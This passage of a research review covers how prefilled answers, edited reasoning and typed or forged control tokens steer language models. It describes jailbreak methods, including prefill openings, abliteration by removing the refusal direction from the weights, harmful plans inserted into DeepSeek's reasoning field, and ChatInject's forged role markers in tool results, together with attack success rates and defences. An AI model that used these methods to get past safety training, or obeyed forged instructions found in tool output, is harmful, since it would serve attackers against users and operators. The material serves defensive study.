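All four lengths fall within the range that the model saw in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer prefills, using harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. Recovery-trained models refused less often as the prefill grew, down to about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. Ordinary models almost never refused by then, so the training still helped, but an attacker could overcome it with a long enough harmful text. Even Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that accepted prefill, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

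As the model runs, Zhang and colleagues' own defence periodically inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant turn. A small classifier then checks the model's internal state at that point for signs of harm. The defence stopped close to 100% of harmful continuations at lengths up to 2,500 tokens. It would suit a company that hosts a model, but someone running the weights at home can leave the classifier out.

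### How later remedies have fared

Training methods from late 2025 and 2026 have helped unevenly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tested a method meant to deepen safety training, but prefill attacks on Qwen3 8B still succeeded 44.5% of the time. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method designed for attacks in the prompt lowered the average success rate of prefill attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models ended at 5.5% or less, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%.

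Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of training instead of adding recovery examples. They trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting with the pairs the models already told apart most easily. This lowered attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points across five attacks, including prefill, compared with the same kind of training in random order.

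The best result comes from training directly on the FAR.AI strategies. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, generated prefills of all 23 types and trained two models to respond as they would have done without them. They measured the extra compliance that prefill causes:

P(comply | request, prefill) − P(comply | request)

It fell to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The models may still answer harmful requests that they would have answered anyway, since the formula subtracts those. Gautam and colleagues drew their training and test prefills from the same strategies and set of requests. A developer can evidently train a model to resist a known list of attacks, but it is less clear whether the protection extends to a prefill written for one particular model, like the kind that defeated gpt-oss.

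Other developers have focused on a different threat, fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the published model further until it stops refusing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines two safeguards designed to withstand this. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, while SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues tested both with prefill and abliteration instead of fine-tuning.

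Prefill added at most 9 percentage points to the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with either safeguard. Abliteration, which edits the model's weights, was far more effective, with success rates of 73% to 96% against SEAM on three sets of requests and 26% to 62% against TAR. The low figures for prefill offer little reassurance, because Kuo and colleagues used the same generic opening for every request. Prefill also added more when combined with abliteration on some smaller models. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, abliteration alone succeeded on 41% of requests, and adding prefill raised this to 80%. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that describes the same attacks and benchmarks, concludes that such defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment.

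A defence against one attack can even make another easier. In November, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven defences in *INSEP*. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm score under prefill, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.101 with no defence. Four defences raised it, one to 0.528. Their own method, INSEP, includes recovery examples and lowered it to 0.022. One of the four was ART, a defence proposed by Kuo and colleagues. It had cut prefill success from 20% to 5% on a small Gemma model, so we can't assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another.

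### Does any of this matter once the weights are public?

There is a strong argument that it doesn't. A person with the weights can remove refusals altogether, and abliteration makes this cheap. It relies on the finding that a model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests largely along one direction, r, which an attacker can estimate from a few hundred prompts. The attacker then changes each matrix W that writes to the model's main internal channel:

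W → (I − r rᵀ) W

Here I is the identity matrix, and r has length 1. The edit removes the part of the weight matrix's output that lies along r, which removes most of the model's tendency to refuse. It requires no training, and free tools automate it. The attacker may not even need to make the edit, since other people have already published edited copies. Struppek and colleagues tested such copies of Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b for comparison and found success rates between 78.2% and 98.3% with no prefill, roughly what all the prefill strategies together achieved on the original models.

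This argument is decisive against restrictions in software. If a library for running local models blocked prefill, an attacker could use another library or delete the check.

It is weaker against training, because the alternatives to prefill have drawbacks. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare successful answers from the original and edited models. For gpt-oss-120b, it judged the prefilled original's answers better in 86.9% of cases, so an attacker who had to switch to the edited copy would probably get worse answers. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it judged the edited copy's answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases, so an attacker would lose nothing by switching.

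Developers can also make the weight edit harder. INSEP trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that abliteration removes. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the harm score after a standard abliteration from 0.801 to 0.052, and after a popular automated tool from 0.847 to 0.171. Brugere and colleagues claim only that this makes an attack harder. They did not test harmful fine-tuning, or an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model. Fine-tuning is a serious gap because, in Qi and colleagues' experiments, six small training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 1.5% to 87.9%.

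Training against prefill is therefore most useful where the attacker can't change the weights. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, some of which accept prefill. Customers of those companies can write the start of an answer but can't edit the model or replace it with an abliterated copy. Resistance to prefill is a modest obstacle for someone with the files on their own computer, and hardly an obstacle at all if they can download a good edited copy.

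### What local users would lose

If models resisted every prefill, people who run them locally would lose much the same abilities as Claude's API customers did, mainly continuing a cut-off text seamlessly and getting past mistaken refusals. They could still force valid JSON, because they control the software that picks each token. Operators who prefill a cautious opening as a safeguard, as Qi and colleagues did with the base Llama, could also no longer rely on the model to follow it.

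Recovery training has a narrower aim, which is to make the model refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones as before. Qi and colleagues' retrained Llama did almost as well as the original on a test of general helpfulness, winning 49.5% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 51.8% for the original. But that test uses ordinary requests with no prefill, so it doesn't measure whether the model would still continue a harmless prefilled opening.

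Broader safeguards can reduce a model's usefulness much more. ART raised the small Gemma model's refusal rate on a set of harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. TAR reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.0% to 47.4%. One defence that Brugere and colleagues compared brought harm on a small Llama model almost to zero, but the model then refused 86% of harmless test questions.

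A developer could check for this kind of damage before release by repeating the FAR.AI mathematics test on the retrained model. In that test, the Qwen3-Next models solved nearly as many problems with most prefills as without them. If a retrained model started to refuse algebra problems because the prefill resembled an attack, its accuracy would drop.

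## Forcing reasoning to start, continue or stop to control cost and behaviour

OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted most prefills until Struppek and colleagues left its reasoning empty. Operators also leave a model's reasoning empty to save money and time. Whoever runs the model can use the thinking tags to turn reasoning on or off. In the first half of 2025, engineers and researchers used these tags to start, prolong or end reasoning, aiming to save tokens and raise benchmark scores.

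### Making R1 start

DeepSeek found that its open-weight R1 models sometimes skipped their reasoning when replying to certain requests. They wrote an opening reasoning tag, a blank line and a closing tag, then answered. The company added a note to R1's documentation warning that this could lower performance and advising operators to begin every reply with the opening tag and a line break.

The operator supplies this prefill of a few characters, and the model writes all the reasoning that follows. DeepSeek gave no benchmark figure with the advice and soon withdrew it. According to the model card for the May 2025 update, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* reproduces, operators no longer need to force the tag.

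The updated model also reasons for longer. On AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition, its average rose from about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question and its accuracy from 70% to 87.5%, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. DeepSeek attributes the higher accuracy to deeper reasoning. But DeepSeek trained the model further to achieve this, so an operator can't use these figures to predict what would happen if they forced an existing model to reason for longer.

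### Budget forcing

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They then controlled the length of the trained model's reasoning with a method they call budget forcing.

To shorten the reasoning, the software counts tokens and writes the closing tag at the limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best answer so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software replaces the model's closing tag with "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and begins to end its reasoning. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

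Budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 15 correct answers to 17. Gains levelled off after six insertions, and blocking the tag too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different insertions, blocking the closing tag twice each time:

| Text inserted | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
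|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the model stops when it chooses | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| None, but the software blocks the closing tag | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to reason for longer without adding a word that prompts it to recheck its work made two of the scores worse. "Wait" did best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem.

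The evidence for using budget forcing to limit reasoning is much stronger. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how often the reasoning stayed within the intended length. It did so in all five test runs with budget forcing, but in only two when the limit was stated in the prompt, because the model can't reliably count tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports the same problem with R1. The paper's prompts set budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and told R1 to take them very seriously, but it reasoned for about 8,000 tokens regardless.

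Later work is mixed on whether forcing longer reasoning helps. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a specially trained new token, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The new token improved accuracy more than "Wait" did on tasks where "Wait" already helped, but brought no significant gain where "Wait" didn't help. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), which inserts "Wait" repeatedly, is more sceptical, and its subtitle calls such scaling a "mirage".

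### Qwen3's stop message

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba trained each Qwen3 model both to reason and to answer directly. The training examples for direct answers contain an empty reasoning block, so a developer can turn reasoning off by having the chat template insert one.

A user can also set a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches that length, the software stops it and inserts a first-person message saying that the user has limited time and that the answer must come from the thinking so far. The software then adds the closing tag, and the model answers. The user chooses only the length of the reasoning, and the model reads Alibaba's message as its own thought. Alibaba did not train Qwen3 specifically to answer from unfinished reasoning, and believes the ability emerged from training on both modes.

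The scores of the largest Qwen3 model show where reasoning is worth paying for:

| Test | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 95.6 | 96.1 |

Between these extremes, Alibaba found that performance rose smoothly with the budget on four tests of mathematics, programming and science.

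On other tasks, a tight budget can be a poor compromise between unlimited reasoning and none. *Sanzaru* (2026) describes a cooperative game in which teams of models must take the right actions on a simulated bomb. Teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash won 20.4% of 216 games without reasoning, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Teams with the cap timed out in 34 fewer games than teams without reasoning, but lost 12 more games to a wrong action.

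Some small models need a cap on their reasoning to function. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models often failed to write the closing tag. Without a cap, they filled their available context with reasoning and scored close to zero. The testers used a setting in vLLM, a program for running open models, to end the reasoning after 32,000 tokens. *REChart* (2026), a study of chart editing, describes inserting a stop message followed by a closing tag as common practice.

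### Skipping the reasoning

Ma, He and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) that skipping the reasoning can also work. Their method, NoThinking, prefills a reasoning block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and closes it. The researchers wrote that sentence, which is false because the model has done no reasoning. They tested the method mainly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

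With a limit of 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, while ordinary reasoning scored 28.9%. To enforce the limit, the researchers cut off the ordinary reasoning and forced a final answer, so the gap partly reflects how poorly reasoning works when cut short. At around 3,500 tokens, ordinary reasoning was better on a single attempt. With no limit, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens but was less accurate on a single attempt on every dataset except the two for formal theorem proving, where it did about as well.

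NoThinking caught up when the model had several attempts. Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.5. An operator can run many short attempts at the same time, which is useful if there is a cheap way to find the correct one. In theorem proving, a program can check every proof, and parallel NoThinking matched full reasoning with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. Most tasks have no such checker.

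*The Coupling Tax* (2026) explains that skipping reasoning helps under tight token limits because the reasoning and the answer share the same allowance. On 200 school arithmetic problems with a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% without reasoning and 66.5% with it. Direct answers took 145 tokens on average, whereas more than half of the attempts with reasoning reached the limit. *AdaptThink* (2025), which uses a truly empty reasoning block, finds that reasoning helps notably only on hard problems. It therefore trains the model to choose whether to reason on each problem.

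An empty block doesn't guarantee that a model stops reasoning. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that some models start reasoning again in the answer and may write a second closing tag. Other parts of the prompt can also control whether a model reasons. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares an empty block with the developer's own "off" setting. With the empty block, the rest of the prompt still indicated that reasoning was on for Qwen3.8-27B and several of Google's Gemma models, and they scored 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points lower on images and video than with the "off" setting. Someone who edits the tags by hand therefore needs to know what else the template changes.

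### Writing guidance into the reasoning

The methods so far mostly let the operator control how long the model reasons. An operator can also control what the reasoning contains, and an experiment with an image generator suggests that this matters more. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (November 2026) replaces the generator's reasoning with other text and scores the images. The images scored 0.88 with no reasoning and 0.83 with filler as long as the usual reasoning. They scored 1.27 with the model's own reasoning, which averaged 131 words, and 1.24 with a single sentence from a different, smaller model.

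Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, used this kind of access to make language models follow instructions better. The software watches the reasoning as the model writes it. If r is the reasoning so far, v is the guidance and S is a set of trigger strings, the rule is

r → [r, v] if r ends with a string in S; otherwise r stays the same

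The trigger for inserting text can be the opening tag, the closing tag or a word such as "wait". The opening tag worked best, probably because a model is harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while in the wrong direction. If a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, the software starts the reasoning with a first-person reminder not to use commas. On IFEval, such reminders raised the share of replies that met every instruction by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points across four models.

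They also tested whether models ignore instructions hidden in the data they process. In each test, the model gets a main task and material containing an unrelated instruction. The inserted guidance tells it to follow only the main task. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model. The last column is a quality score for the main task when no instruction is hidden in the data.

| Method | Hidden instructions ignored | Quality on the main task |
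|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.8% | 81.8% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Guidance in the reasoning | 50.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 66.4% | 80.9% |

A reminder in the prompt, which any customer can add, achieved about three quarters of the gain from guidance in the reasoning. Using both worked much better than using either alone, but the model still followed a third of the hidden instructions.

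To improve safety, Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model describes itself as helpful, respectful and honest. The R1 models had refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests in a test called XSTest. The sentence raised this rate by more than 40 percentage points, and the two larger models still answered nearly all the harmless requests. However, the original rate was very low compared with that of OpenAI's o3-mini, which refused almost all the harmful requests without the added sentence. Longer safety guidance further increased refusals of harmful requests, but it also led to more refusals of harmless ones.

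*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects a model's reading of "some" and "or", includes a useful check for experiments of this kind. The researchers insert either guidance about what a speaker means or a neutral sentence of the same length into the model's reasoning. Comparing the two can show whether a gain comes from the guidance or just from the extra text.

Thinking Intervention requires no training and very little computation, so a company that runs an open-weight model can adopt it easily. But Wu and colleagues warn that a public API for editing a closed model's reasoning could help attackers get past safeguards by letting them put malicious text where the helpful sentence would go.

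### From tags to settings

Customers of closed models mostly couldn't use these methods. Ma and colleagues left such models out of their tests because they had no way to intervene in them. Providers instead offered settings, which have become less exact over time.

Anthropic first let customers set a maximum number of reasoning tokens. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude might not use the whole budget, especially above 32,000 tokens. The company now recommends adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides whether to reason and for how long. The customer can influence this with an effort level, which affects the whole response. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its current guide, lists what each model accepts, and the Opus models show the change clearly:

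| Model | Fixed reasoning budget | Reasoning turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Accepted, but due for removal | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Error 400 | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 5 | Error 400 | Accepted except at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error 400 | Error 400 |

DeepSeek's models have moved in a similar direction. Together AI, which hosts open models, offers DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on by default and two effort levels.

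Adaptive thinking can handle a mix of requests better than a fixed reasoning budget. If a company sends both simple questions and difficult proofs, a budget large enough for the proofs doesn't limit wasted reasoning on the simple questions. A model that estimates difficulty well can use fewer tokens on the simple questions without the customer having to sort the requests first.

An effort setting still changes the text the model reads. Anthropic explains that it writes the thinking configuration and effort level into the prompt. *Entertain, then Cancel* notes that the effort levels of gpt-oss also change its system prompt or template. The customer picks a level from a short list, and the provider decides the wording and where it goes.

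With adaptive thinking, customers keep rough control over cost and depth, but they lose the guarantee of room for an answer. Suppose a customer allows 16,000 tokens for a response. A reasoning budget of 10,000 left at least 6,000 for the answer. With adaptive thinking, only the total is a strict limit, and Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance". If the reasoning uses nearly all 16,000 tokens, the answer is cut off or never starts, and the customer still pays. Budget forcing would have ended the reasoning early enough for the model to answer.

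Customers also can't make the model check its work by inserting "Wait" or place a reminder where Wu and colleagues found it most effective. Researchers can no longer hold the length of reasoning constant while they change something else. In return, the provider can let customers adjust cost without letting them write the model's reasoning. It can also refuse combinations that work badly. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text or includes internal tags in its visible reply.

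People who run open-weight models can both use a model's effort levels, where it has them, and write the tags themselves when they need an exact limit.

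## DeepSeek's editable reasoning field

DeepSeek lets its API customers write the model's reasoning, which otherwise mostly requires running the weights oneself. A customer can send a passage of reasoning with a request, and the model answers as if it had written the passage itself. In September 2026, Brůna and colleagues published a test in which the passage was a plan for something harmful. The plan alone had almost no effect, but on two of the three models it made a prefilled answer much more likely to turn harmful.

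### What customers can send

The field grew out of ordinary prefill. DeepSeek (2024) introduced "chat prefix completion" in July 2024, six months before it released R1. The feature was meant for setting an answer's format, such as making it start with a block of Python code, and for continuing an answer that had reached the length limit. Claude's customers also used prefill for both purposes. Any DeepSeek customer could use the feature by sending requests to a separate beta address.

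The feature now covers reasoning as well. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the current developer reference, describes a field called `reasoning_content` as input for the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, in the last assistant message. The field works only at the beta address with the prefix setting turned on. The reference doesn't explain why a customer would want the field, but the most likely reason is to continue answers that were cut off. Unless the customer sends back the reasoning along with the unfinished text, the model has to continue without it.

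Customers also return reasoning to DeepSeek during tool tasks. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the API ignores earlier reasoning in an ordinary conversation, but when a request includes tools, the customer must send all the earlier reasoning back each time or get error 400. Having that reasoning lets the model continue the same plan from one tool call to the next.

Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets a similar rule for its MiMo models and explains that missing reasoning leaves the model with incomplete context. DeepSeek's reasoning is transmitted as readable text, and DeepSeek's guide doesn't mention a signature that would reveal an edit.

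### Six versions of each request

Brůna and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They sent six versions of each to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 1,800 cases.

The six versions combine three ways to start the answer with two ways to treat the reasoning. The researchers supplied no opening, a generic agreement, or an agreement that named the task. They either left the reasoning alone or inserted a first-person plan for carrying out the request. An older open model without safety training wrote a separate plan for each request, and the researchers ended every plan with the same sentence to discourage the target model from reasoning further. They put the plan in the reasoning field for DeepSeek, and in the answer, between imitation thinking tags, for Gemini and Claude.

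DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged the answers, reading only the text that the target model had generated. It scored sufficiently harmful answers as hits, even if the target model stopped later. A partial hit contained more than one sentence of harmful material before the target model broke off, and anything less was a miss. The success rate counts only hits. The table gives hits as percentages, with partial hits in brackets.

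| Inserted reasoning | Start of the answer | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) |
| None | General agreement | 19 (22) | 78 (1) | 1 (2) |
| None | Agreement naming the task | 56 (2) | 83 (0) | 1 (1) |
| Harmful plan | None | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Harmful plan | General agreement | 65 (3) | 99 (0) | 1 (8) |
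| Harmful plan | Agreement naming the task | 76 (1) | 97 (0) | 0 (5) |

Four requests to Gemini produced no usable answer, so its two figures for general agreement come from 99 cases without a plan and 97 with one.

A plan without an opening did not change any of the three models' rates. With an opening, the same plans raised DeepSeek's rate by 46 percentage points for general agreement and 20 for agreement that named the task. Gemini's rate rose by 21 and 14 points. Gemini's 99% and 97% differ by only two failures (one against three), too few to be meaningful.

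Haiku produced three hits in 600 cases, but the plans still seem to have had some effect on it. With general agreement, its partial hits rose from 2% to 8% when the researchers added a plan, though Haiku then stopped itself.

Brůna and colleagues expected a model with an exposed reasoning channel to resist a prefilled opening better, because it could correct itself in its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek did resist openings better than Gemini, and it often turned back, as its 22% rate of partial hits shows. In one case it began to list materials for making counterfeit goods, then called this a terrible idea and refused to continue. But it made that correction in the answer, not in the reasoning. The two models also differ in their training and much else, so the comparison can't show that the reasoning channel caused DeepSeek's greater resistance.

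### Why the reasoning failed alone

Brůna and colleagues explain this by where the inserted text ends and the model takes over. The plan ends with a finished sentence or a closing tag, so many tokens could plausibly come next, including the start of a refusal. The general opening stops mid-sentence, just before the content it introduces, so most of the probability goes to tokens that supply that content, and few of those begin a refusal.

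A rough calculation with the table's figures shows how a plan can have a large effect and still achieve nothing alone. After the general opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash went on to a harmful answer 19% of the time without a plan and 65% with one. Suppose that when it writes its own opening, it agrees to help 1% of the time, with or without a plan. If it then behaves as it did after the supplied opening, the plan alone succeeds in

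0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065

of cases. That is less than one in 100, so a test of 100 requests could easily find none. The plan would mainly keep the model from turning back once it had started to comply, and the model would almost never start without help.

This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. But Brůna and colleagues infer their explanation from the success rates and did not measure the probabilities. Their evidence is that the same plans worked once they added an opening. An opening both leaves a sentence unfinished and commits the model to helping, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The opening that names the task is a problem for the explanation, because it is a complete clause that lacks only punctuation, yet it worked much better on DeepSeek than the unfinished one. Perhaps openings work by committing the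 model to provide something specific.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, so researchers could test this by running it themselves and comparing the probability of a refusal after each type of ending. They could also try a finished sentence of agreement, or an unfinished sentence unrelated to the request.

The experiment also has no harmless reasoning for comparison, so some of the rise from 19% to 65% could come from the presence of any finished reasoning rather than from the harmful plan. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes a design that would help separate these effects. It replaces a step of a model's reasoning with a random paragraph from Wikipedia, or with the start of reasoning about another topic.

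The result also doesn't prove that inserted reasoning always fails on its own. The inserted plans came from an unrelated model, and plans in DeepSeek's own style might work better. Struppek and colleagues found that some reasoning models resisted generic prefills but not those written specifically for them.

### How reliable the figures are

The main contrasts are too large to be flukes, but the exact rates are less reliable. All 100 requests come from one dataset. One of the researchers checked the judge by scoring 100 DeepSeek answers by hand, all from the version with a plan and general agreement, and the scores matched in 92 cases. The average error of 0.09 points implies that seven of the other eight scores differed by one step and only one mistook a hit for a miss or the reverse. Errors of that size can't explain a rise from 0% to 65%, though they could affect Haiku's few partial hits.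 Nobody checked the judge on Gemini's or Claude's answers, and in a third of the cases the judge rated its own model's output.

The three models are also their developers' faster, cheaper versions, and larger ones might do better or worse. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company released V4 Flash in April 2026, repeated its post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model responds) in July, and replaced the model with V4.1 Flash on 10 September. The rates of 65% and 76% therefore describe a model that DeepSeek no longer offers through its API, although the API still has the reasoning field.

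### Changing the interface or the model

The results suggest that removing the reasoning field from the interface would do little to stop the attack, which worked best on Gemini, a model with no such field. A DeepSeek customer without the field could probably put a plan between imitation tags in the answer, as the researchers did on Gemini. Openings alone, without a plan, also succeeded on DeepSeek in 19% and 56% of cases.

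Blocking the opening would have prevented nearly every hit in this test. DeepSeek's current design instead requires customers to turn on prefill to use the reasoning field, so anyone who can insert a plan can also insert the opening that makes it work. If DeepSeek blocked prefill, its customers would lose what Claude's customers lost. They could also still edit the reasoning they return during tool tasks, and the experiment did not test those edits.

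Haiku's results are the best argument for training. Brůna and colleagues conclude from them that developers can fix the weakness at scale, but note that customers can't turn off the safety measures on Claude's API, whereas Gemini's filters are off by default and DeepSeek doesn't document its own. Some of Haiku's resistance may therefore come from software around the model.

Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, other companies can host copies of its models. Training a model to resist edited reasoning also protects those copies, which a block in DeepSeek's own API can't do. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so a hosted API is the cheap way for most would-be attackers to use it.

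Since 13 November 2026, DeepSeek has offered a third kind of safeguard, a review of the model's input and output that customers can request. The review returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. DeepSeek advises companies that serve the public to turn it on. This fits its terms of service, in which DeepSeek describes its platform as "neutral, basic model technology services" that form only a part of its customers' systems.

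The review can help a company whose users ask for harmful things, but it is a weak defence against this attack because the customer who inserts the plan also decides whether the review runs. DeepSeek could require the review for any request that supplies an opening or reasoning. Brůna and colleagues recommend screening both, along with the user's message, but warn that these checks add cost and can themselves be attacked.

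## Control tokens typed into ordinary text, and templates shipped with model files

DeepSeek's customers can insert reasoning through a field the company provides. End users and people who write web pages have no such field, but they can type the characters that spell a control token and hope the software converts them into the real one. Someone who distributes model files has a more reliable method, because the file usually contains the chat template, which decides where every control token goes.

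### How typed characters become a control token

Suppose a developer asks a Qwen model "What does X do?", where X is the text of Qwen's turn-end marker. The software can prepare this question in two ways.

In the unsafe procedure, the template joins all the messages and markers into one string. The tokenizer then replaces every reserved marker with its number, and it can't distinguish a marker the template added from one the developer typed. The safe procedure, which Yeung recommends, converts the text of each message to numbers before adding the control tokens.

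| Part of the user's turn | Whole string at once | Each message separately |
|---|---|---|
| Start of turn | 151644 | 151644 |
| "What does" | Ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens |
| The typed marker | 151645, which ends the turn | Several ordinary tokens for its brackets, bars and letters |
| "do?" | Ordinary tokens outside any turn | Ordinary tokens |
| End of turn | 151645 | 151645 |

The model receives the whole question under the safe procedure, but under the unsafe one the question ends after two words, so the model will probably give a confused answer. The developer in this example meant no harm, but the same mistake lets someone else deliberately end the user's turn and open a new one in the name of the operator or the model.

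Karpathy's comparison to SQL injection closely fits the unsafe procedure and also suggests the remedy. Programmers stopped SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as code. Converting each message separately applies the same idea, but it protects a model less well because the model may still follow ordinary characters that look like a marker.

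### Early attacks and why they faded

Two attacks from 2024, ChatBug and Virtual Context, used control tokens to jailbreak models. One version of ChatBug altered or left out expected markers. Another put a forged assistant turn, with an agreeable opening, inside the user's message. Virtual Context disguised a similar forged exchange and relied on the model to decode it.

In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested ChatBug and Virtual Context on four open-weight models. On average, a plain request succeeded 28.0% of the time, the two versions of ChatBug 25.6% and 29.0%, and Virtual Context 34.7%.

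The forged assistant turn failed mainly because the software adds its own markers after the user's text. The model's input therefore contains an agreeable opening, the end of a turn, and the start of another assistant turn, so the model is unlikely to continue the forgery. The altered markers require an interface that accepts a bare string with no template, and most large services have withdrawn theirs.

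### Forged turns in tool results

Attackers can also put forged markers in material that an agent reads while it works for someone else. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested this form of prompt injection in *ChatInject*. The attacker controls only what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and doesn't know what the user asked for.

The usual plain-text attack puts an attention-grabbing sentence before the malicious instruction. ChatInject wraps that sentence in system-message markers and the instruction in user-message markers. In a longer variant, the tool result contains an invented seven-turn conversation written by GPT-4.1. The user and the assistant in this conversation gradually agree that the harmful step is necessary. The researchers tested the conversation both as plain text and with forged markers.

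The table shows how often each attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes every step the attacker wanted. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction with forged markers | Plain conversation | Conversation with forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
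| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| Average | 5.2 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 39.0 |

The markers made the biggest difference on gpt-oss, which almost never followed the plain instruction but followed the marked one about half the time. OpenAI trains gpt-oss to rank roles, so it may have ignored the plain instruction because it came from a tool and followed the marked one because it seemed to come from the user. On InjecAgent, a second set of tasks, forged markers raised the average rate of following a single instruction from 15.1% to 45.9%.

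Forged reasoning and tool-call markers usually helped the attacker further. Adding an agreeable word between thinking tags raised the attack success rate for Qwen3 on AgentDojo from 54.8% to 66.1%, but slightly lowered it for gpt-oss.

The attack often disrupts the user's own task, which might alert the user. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain attack and 35.0% under the attack with forged markers.

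### When the attacker doesn't know the markers

An attacker often can't tell which model an agent uses, and providers of closed models don't publish their templates. Chang and colleagues therefore tried markers from open models on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On InjecAgent, Qwen3's markers raised the attack success rate to 27–32% on all three, compared with less than 10% for plain text. Gemma's markers raised it from 2.3% to 50.9% on Grok-3.

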